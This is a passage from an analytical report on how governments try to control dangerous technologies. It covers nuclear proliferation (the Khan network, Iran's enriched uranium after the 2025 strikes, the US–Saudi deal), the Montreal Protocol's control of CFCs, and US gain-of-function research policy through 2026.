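Alliances are one explanation. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for their own bombs. It could also threaten to withdraw its protection, as it did when South Korea was trying to get a reprocessing plant in the 1970s. But protection was not always enough, since Britain and France both built bombs while they were in NATO.

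Countries also lose interest in nuclear weapons when a threat recedes or public opinion turns. Sweden studied the bomb for years and gave it up in the 1960s, partly because of cost and domestic opposition. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting on its borders were ending. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent the weapons on their soil to Russia in return for security assurances and other benefits. Russia's later invasions of Ukraine have made that precedent less attractive.

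Some demand-side explanations have less support than others. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons, although many diplomats hold that other countries would want the bomb less if the nuclear powers relied on it less.

Safeguards may also reduce demand for nuclear weapons, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A country that can see its neighbour's uranium accounts has less reason to fear a secret bomb, and so less reason to build its own. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. On this view, inspection is valuable partly because it lets governments prove they are keeping to the rules.

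### The Khan network

Pakistan's path to the bomb shows how a country can use another route when suppliers close one. While France was reconsidering its sale of a reprocessing plant, Pakistan was already working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and knew who made the parts. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms, which was sometimes possible because the parts were not on any control list.

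Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through traders and workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian workshop that made parts. None of the middlemen belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules apply only to governments that choose to follow them.

The network also escaped notice because buyers hid their sources. According to a timeline by the American broadcaster KTVZ, the dossier Iran gave the IAEA on its programme in October 2003 did not include where its centrifuge components had come from. That same month Western officials intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, which soon gave up its programme. Khan confessed in February 2004. The UN Security Council then required every country to control exports of such technology, including those outside the suppliers' club.

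Displacement was therefore real but incomplete. Buyers found a supplier outside the control, as sceptics would expect. But Libya, despite its money and years of help from Khan, never got a working enrichment plant, because it lacked the engineers to run the machines it bought.

Khan's trade also exposed a weakness in the idea that a few reliable sellers can control a choke point. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that a supplier's strategic position best explains why it gives sensitive nuclear help. In his account, governments tend to help countries they could not dominate militarily anyway, especially when the recipient's bomb would trouble a shared enemy. France and China understood the danger but judged that it would fall mainly on other countries.

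### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, bought from Khan, and has since tested nearly every part of the system. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapons in 2003, though it continued to develop enrichment. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, kept only a small stock of enriched uranium and accepted close inspection, and in exchange other countries lifted sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits and reduced inspectors' access.

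The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that by 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Shafaq News reports that this stock would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

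On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November after another board resolution.

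Iran and the United States held talks in February 2026. According to officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then run a limited programme under broad inspection, with no stockpile of enriched gas. Two days after the last round, the United States and Israel attacked again.

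The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working in June 2025. It also left outsiders without most of their information about the programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting took place at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and that Iran has still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's satellite pictures had earlier shown regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of that uranium.

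Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The number of centrifuges is also uncertain, because inspectors lost access in February 2021, long before the strikes, to the workshops that make them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours negotiated limits, told reporters that Iran may have moved some centrifuges to a secret site (Defense One, 2026).

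Iran's foreign ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks for the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the board's original finding, which came before them, but they do partly explain the loss of access since. Iran says that safe access to the damaged sites is impossible, while the IAEA has said repeatedly that no technical reason keeps its inspectors out.

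In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had waited more than a year after finding the breach. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) says the delay was meant to give Iran a chance to comply. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects little to follow, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto action. The last time the board reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions.

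Until the strikes of June 2025, nuclear material accounting did most of what its designers intended. Inspectors knew the size of Iran's most dangerous uranium stock to within a few kilograms, and governments had years of warning that it was growing, but they had no agreed response. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also gave it a reason to hide what it had. Outsiders do not know enough about the missing uranium and centrifuges to tell whether Iran is now further from a bomb.

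Force also leaves the demand for a bomb in place and may increase it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that attacks "cannot eliminate Tehran's capability to build the bomb", and that an agreement with clear benefits for Iran would do more to reduce Iran's incentive to build one. The 2015 agreement also left much of the capability in place, as its critics could fairly answer, but it let inspectors see the material, which is very valuable when the main fear is a secret plant.

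An initial agreement between the two countries in June 2026 would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials quoted in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November the uranium was still unaccounted for, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that mediators had proposed a return to the 3.67% enrichment limit. Inspectors could easily verify dilution if they could find the uranium, but a limit on future enrichment would be harder to trust without a full count of the centrifuges.

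### A new path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia

The United States is pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium, but in July 2026 it signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran's rival, Saudi Arabia, that could lead to enrichment there. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. Buyers in such agreements are usually expected to adopt the Additional Protocol. This agreement relies instead on a separate American–Saudi inspection arrangement, which covers only facilities under the agreement, not others that Saudi Arabia might build later.

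In a 2009 agreement with the United States, by contrast, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at all, but it kept the right to ask for new terms if a neighbour got better ones. A concession to one buyer can therefore weaken a limit that another has already accepted.

Supporters can argue that Saudi Arabia might otherwise buy from a supplier that asks for less, and that American involvement would give Washington some influence over the programme. AGSI lists that influence and large commercial opportunities among the benefits to the United States. *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Congress has the right to review the agreement and could oppose it because it might start a nuclear arms race in the Middle East. The agreement is due to come into force in December 2026, although the next Congress could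 still make it hard to carry out.

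## Can control catch up with a technology in wide use? CFCs

Governments began trying to control nuclear material when only a few of them had any. They could not act that early with CFCs, which had been on sale for more than forty years before anybody knew they were dangerous. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire. CFCs did neither, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam, air conditioners and baths for cleaning electronic parts.

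The case also allows an unusually direct comparison between controlling use and controlling production. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and the treaty of 1987 limited their production. Both measures came late, when CFCs were already in wide use, and scientists could measure the gases in the air throughout.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 km up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. CFCs reach this layer because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone in two steps:

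Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom may destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The damage is worst over Antarctica in spring, because icy clouds in the very cold air there turn chlorine into its most reactive forms. The damage also lasts a long time, because CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years on average, and CFC-12, the other main CFC, for about a hundred.

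Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the warning in 1974. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe what followed in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Molina and Rowland told the press that losing 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and ban of CFC sprays. Manufacturers bought full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, reportedly suggested that the pair were Soviet agents.

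Yet the industry had already begun to ask where its gases went. In 1972 the American chemical company DuPont invited other makers to discuss the nearly one billion pounds (about 450,000 tonnes) that escaped each year. Nineteen companies then set up a research panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million. But the industry still fought restrictions for more than a decade.

### The ban on spray cans

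Spray cans were the obvious first target because they accounted for about half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and more than half worldwide. They were also easy to change, since butane or a hand pump can dispense deodorant just as well. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson dropped CFCs and advertised the fact, and competitors followed. According to Andersen and colleagues, almost every American company had switched before the ban took effect, so consumers and competition between firms had already brought about much of the change.

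The ban covered CFCs only as propellants. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records that manufacturers could still put them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients. Canada, Sweden and a few other countries also acted, but most of Europe did not. European firms said they had no alternatives, even though the sprays they sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

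By the industry's figures, world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 it was back to about 810,000, because manufacturers were using more CFCs in air conditioning, foam and electronics. Even if a ban removes half of all use, total use returns to its original level in about ten years if the other half grows by 7% a year.

The ban was still worthwhile. It helped keep production below its peak for over a decade at little cost, since the other propellants were cheaper. In Mexico, the spray industry switched because of the low price, with government support. But every other growing use of CFCs would have needed its own ban, and few of these uses had such a cheap replacement.

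Diplomats argued over this same choice in the early 1980s. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted every country to ban most CFC sprays, as several of them had done. The European Community preferred a cap on CFC production capacity. Each side proposed what would cost it least. The Community rightly objected that growth in other uses would overtake a spray-can ban. Its own factories, however, had so much spare capacity that their output could have grown for years under the cap, as the other side rightly pointed out. The two sides did not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

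### Limits on production

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required countries to freeze five CFCs at their 1986 level and then cut them to half that level by 1998. It also froze halons, related gases used to put out fires, from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could wait ten years.

The limits applied both to production and to what the treaty calls consumption:

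consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty limits both production and consumption, because a rich country could have met a limit on production alone by closing its factories and importing the gas, and a limit on consumption alone would have let its factories keep running for export. The treaty also weights each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. CFC-11 and CFC-12 count as 1, CFC-113 as 0.8 and CFC-115 as 0.6.

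The treaty capped the total damage from each country's CFCs and let the country decide which uses to give up. Suppose that in 1986 a country made 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, and exported 2,000 tonnes of the CFC-12. Each tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes, so the country's weighted production was 14,000 tonnes and its consumption, which excludes exports, was 12,000. The 1998 limits would be half those amounts, or 7,000 and 6,000 tonnes. If electronics firms kept using all their CFC-113, which counts as 4,000 tonnes, the country could still make 3,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and export 1,000 of them. It would meet both limits exactly, but its own use of CFC-12 would have to fall from 8,000 tonnes to 2,000.

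The United States let the market determine which users gave up CFCs first. In 1988 EPA gave producers and importers tradable allowances. Only five American companies made CFCs, so officials had far fewer firms to watch than if they had regulated every garage that refilled car air conditioners. As supply shrank, prices rose. Congress added a tax of about $3 per kilogram from 1990, roughly twice what the gas had cost. Users who could switch cheaply did so first, without officials having to identify them.

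Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later many products containing them, from non-members, so a country that stayed out would have had few customers. The parties can still restrict trade to put pressure on members that break the rules. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-destroying gases that many firms had adopted as temporary substitutes for CFCs. This was the first time the parties had suspended a country's trade in controlled gases, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

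The original cuts were too small to repair the ozone layer, because even at half the 1986 rate, CFCs would have entered the air faster than they broke down. But the treaty provided for expert reviews at least every four years, and the parties could tighten limits on gases already covered without every country ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding new gases did require ratification. Amendments brought in carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform in 1990, HCFCs in 1992 and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016. Companies had adopted HFCs to replace the gases restricted earlier. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they strongly warm the climate.

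The 1990 meeting also created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty, joined within two years. The worldwide ban on CFCs took effect in 2010, except for their use as raw materials for other chemicals.

### Rival explanations of the treaty's success

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Andersen and colleagues give much of the credit to persistent leadership by scientists, officials and companies. Their account is well informed but comes from insiders, including Marco Gonzalez, who used to run the Secretariat.

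The small number of producers made it feasible to control CFCs. Almost every country that made them signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, so buyers had few other suppliers. But there were also few producers in 1974, when hardly any government limited production, so some other change must explain why governments acted when they did.

One possible explanation is DuPont's commercial interest. The company, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called for international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. Sceptics inferred that it wanted to replace a cheap product with expensive ones that it could patent. Experts assembled by the EPA estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. Few customers would pay that much more while they could still buy CFCs, so a company with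 substitutes to sell had reason to want a worldwide limit.

The theory is weaker on timing. Substitutes explain why the industry's resistance collapsed so quickly, but not why governments began to press it. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when the threat returned, so its interest in them was largely a response to expected control. Its British rival ICI was still stalling after the treaty was signed. The industry also lost most of its market. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting gases switched to HFCs. The other 85% or so were replaced by different methods, avoided through better containment or simply ended.

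The ozone hole is a better explanation of the urgency. In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Several research stations had recorded a loss of about 20% in 1981, but none published the result or checked it with the others, because nobody had predicted a loss there. The discovery showed that ozone loss, until then a forecast, was already happening, but it did not prove the cause. Susan Solomon, an American chemist, went to Antarctica with other scientists in 1986 and found evidence that chlorine was responsible, but the results of the research flights that convinced most doubters came out just after the signing. The hole probably did more to bring about the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992 than to settle the terms of 1987.

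How much the treaty achieved is also open to dispute. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts were consistent with countries doing what suited them anyway. Many had reduced their CFC use well before the treaty required it. Such cuts add nothing to a treaty's score on Helm and Sprinz's measure of effectiveness. The argument is reasonable for rich countries in the late 1980s, but much less convincing for what came later. China and India joined only after the others had offered money, and companies invested in substitutes partly because they expected their competitors to face the same limits. Since these causes worked together in a single case, nobody can say how much either the treaty or the ozone hole would have achieved without the other.

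### CFC-11 production detected from the air

The treaty relies on governments to report what their factories make, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. The gas was still leaking from old foam and refrigerators, but those leaks should have shrunk every year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues found that CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Because they knew how quickly the gas breaks down, they could calculate that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

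The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and that year global emissions fell to about their level before the rise.

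As with Iraq's secret enrichment programme, the evidence came from outside the official accounts. But CFC producers cannot hide their product for ever, because it escapes and mixes into air that anyone can sample. Even so, the first published warning came about six years after the extra emissions began, and scientists could name provinces only because two stations happened to be downwind. They never located the rest of the increase, because much of the world has no stations near enough.

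Governments have not filled those gaps. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new monitoring stations, especially in developing countries, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, also exceed what countries report, for reasons that remain unclear. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

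### The feedstock exemption

A feedstock is a chemical that a factory converts into another chemical. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting gases used as feedstocks, since a gas that ends up as plastic never reaches the stratosphere. In the 1990s the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5% of what they produced. The estimate seemed safe because people who let feedstock escape would be "leaking their profits", as a chemist quoted in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) puts it. The advisers also expected feedstock use to decline, because carbon tetrachloride, an important feedstock, was mainly used to make CFCs.

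Both expectations were wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Typical leakage is now about 3.6% of production, with 2.5% escaping while factories make the gas, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% while factories convert it into other chemicals. For carbon tetrachloride the total is 4.3%. Anyone who assumed in 2000 that use would stay level and 0.5% would leak would have underestimated today's leakage by a factor of about nineteen (2.63 × 7.2). That factor is based on tonnes and overstates the extra damage to ozone, because much of the recent growth has been in gases that destroy less ozone per tonne.

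Scientists also found this error by measuring the air. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride should have been small after 2010, but measurements still showed tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Old landfills and PVC manufacture, which creates the gas as a by-product, could not account for all of it, so researchers raised their estimate of feedstock leakage.

Part of the growth comes from making replacements for regulated gases. Chemical companies use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins, which are replacing HFCs, just as HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs. Other feedstocks go into non-stick coatings and a plastic used in electric-car batteries. The treaty removed ozone-depleting gases from refrigerators, but they still leak from factories that make newer refrigerants, so emissions have shifted from one stage of the supply chain to another.

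Reimann and colleagues estimate when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions will return to their 1980 level. With leakage at 0.5%, the date is 2066. At the present rate it is 2073, about seven years later (range six to eleven). If feedstock use keeps growing until 2050 as fast as it did in the past decade, the delay will be well over ten years. With no leakage at all, the date would be 2065, only a year earlier than with 0.5%. Cutting leakage to 0.5%, the rate the advisers once assumed, could therefore achieve nearly all the benefit without a ban on feedstocks.

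The exemption lasted so long partly because countries had to report how much feedstock they made and used but faced no limit if the assumption about leakage proved wrong. In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on minimising these emissions, but in November 2025 they postponed further action. The Ozone Secretariat's list of main outcomes from the Kigali meeting a year later does not include a limit on feedstocks. The parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. Their advisers had recommended between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, though the United States and Australia argued that earlier funding had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

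### Decades of ozone loss

The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if governments kept their policies in place, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The 2040 date is earlier than the dates Reimann and colleagues give because it refers to the ozone itself, not to the gases that destroy it. Greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere, which slows some of the destruction, so ozone can recover before the chlorine has gone. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

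The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, one of the scientists involved, estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their 2000 peak. The concentration of those gases is a steadier measure. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

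Controlling CFCs probably prevented very great harm. In 2009 Newman and other scientists modelled a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 the modelled world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. Some governments would surely have acted before then, so the model exaggerates what the treaty alone prevented. But it shows that late control can still avert most of a harm that builds up gradually.

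The ozone loss that controls did not prevent is also large. The Antarctic hole has opened every spring since about 1981 and may not close for good until the late 2060s, more than eighty years later. The loss outside the polar regions has been only a few per cent, but most people live there. Old equipment adds to the delay. Halon 1301 still protects aircraft engines and cargo holds from fire, and planes now in production will depend on it for at least fifty years, although the treaty's experts expect supplies to run out around 2035.

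Some of this harm was unavoidable, because nobody in the 1930s understood how CFCs could damage the ozone layer. But companies made some 9 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the thirteen years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty. Scientists measure the ozone layer's recovery against its state in 1980, six years after the warning, so a steep cut in production soon after the warning might have prevented much of the Antarctic hole. Governments would have had to make that cut based on a disputed theory, before anyone had observed the damage.

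## Does restricting research reduce danger or move it? Gain-of-function research

Governments made deep cuts in CFC production only after scientists had observed the damage. They cannot safely wait that long with a virus that a laboratory has made more dangerous, because the first visible damage might be a pandemic. The US government has therefore tried to stop or review some experiments in advance. Its main tool is the power to withhold research funding, which NIH also used for recombinant DNA. A laboratory that loses funding may drop the work, but someone else may take it up with other funding.

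Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is routine. Vaccine makers, for example, adapt flu viruses to grow well in eggs. The dispute is about a much smaller body of work that might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines and drugs.

### Two flu papers and two pauses

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic, and which changes health officials should look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that somebody might copy the work.

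NIH had already paid for the experiments, so the argument was about publication. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. In March 2012 it read revised versions and changed its mind, though by only 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch paper. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. Both papers appeared in full that year. Publication was a late stage to intervene, because the viruses already existed and many people had read the drafts.

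In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted about a year. As in 1974, specialists stopped their own experiments, but this time the most disputed ones were already complete.

The next pause followed accidents that came to light in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on NIH's campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to trust the best-equipped laboratories. In October the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said the pause had halted 21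 projects and NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for grants to make viruses more dangerous, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. A health department committee would examine any project likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. By 2021 it had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps very few were that dangerous, but the committee saw only what the funding agency chose to send it. NIH did not send it a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, saying that nobody had shown those viruses to infect people. Critics thought this uncertainty was a reason to review the grant.

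### A policy withdrawn before it began

In May 2024 the White House issued a wider policy. It combined the rules on pathogens that could cause a pandemic with older rules on research that somebody might misuse. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that the policy vastly increased the number of agents and experiments needing review and would heavily burden researchers.

The universities prepared for the 2024 policy anyway, and it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later NIH stopped taking applications for such research and withdrew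 its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June it told grantees to search their existing projects for anything that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

The search led to a pause on 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on how American scientists reacted. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is odd for it to make up so much of a list of pandemic dangers. The replacement policy was due in September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. For more than a year, laboratories had to judge their work by a brief definition in the president's order.

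### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any microbe or toxin that can cause disease or other harm, where earlier rules had relied on lists. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

1. increasing the harm an agent does, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
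3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing the species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a collapse in trade in an important crop. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this condition and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after an independent review.

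Suppose a university team wants to learn how the tuberculosis bacterium might become resistant to a new drug. Resistance is on the list, so the team has to decide whether the work could do serious harm to society. If the lead scientist thinks it couldn't, she says so in writing, and a new federal review board may later audit her answer. If she thinks it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The board has about 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund it. If the project is funded and the work begins to look like the prohibited kind, the team must stop and report within 24 hours.

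The board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If it audited a random 25% every year, a scientist who gave one false answer a year would have a 76% chance of an audit within five years (1 − 0.75⁵). After a violation, the scientist or the whole institution can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch their own staff, but also a reason to discourage harmless work that an auditor might misread.

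The new board addresses a weakness of the 2017 system, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether anyone else should examine it. But the board is only partly independent, because federal agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the funding agency still makes the final decision. Senior officials can ask for a faster review in an emergency or when national security is at stake.

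The policy also binds only institutions that take federal money. It encourages others to follow its rules, although refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Even a university with federal grants could apparently do the prohibited work with a foundation's money if it reported the project each year. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research by Americans would require a new law.

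Purely computational research is mostly exempt. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that officials chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects. The exemption protects a great deal of ordinary modelling, but it also means that the rules usually apply only once scientists propose to make the agent they have designed.

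### Putting it into effect

The policy contains two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. Counted from 20 July, these fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. The review board was due by 18 October.

Officials will lift the suspension of the flagged projects only when both the guidance and the board are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that the projects were still on hold in September. In early December neither the guidance nor an announcement of the board was easy to find, though recent notices can take time to appear in searches. A scientist whose project NIH paused in the summer of 2025 may therefore have waited well over a year for a decision on whether it was dangerous.

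### The cost of an accident and the value of the research

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the risk of work on highly transmissible, virulent flu. They calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The lower toll corresponds to a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people.

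Fouchier replied that general records did not apply to his laboratory, which had stricter containment and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That risk is more than three million times smaller than even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure. At that rate, the same pandemic of 20 million deaths would mean less than one expected death per thousand years, and almost any useful result would justify the work.

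The gap is so wide that the result of the test p × e × H > B depends on which estimate of p the analyst uses. Fouchier's figure is harder to believe because it leaves no room for unforeseen mistakes. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also depends on untestable assumptions about how easily an altered virus would spread among people.

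COVID-19 has made the argument more bitter without settling it. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory that had either altered it or collected it from nature. Others think it passed to people from wild or farmed animals, pointing to early cases around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. Nobody has published proof that a laboratory had the virus before the outbreak, and nobody has found an animal that was infected before it. If an unaltered natural virus escaped from a laboratory, a ban on altering viruses would not have prevented the pandemic, but stricter rules for collecting and storing them might have.

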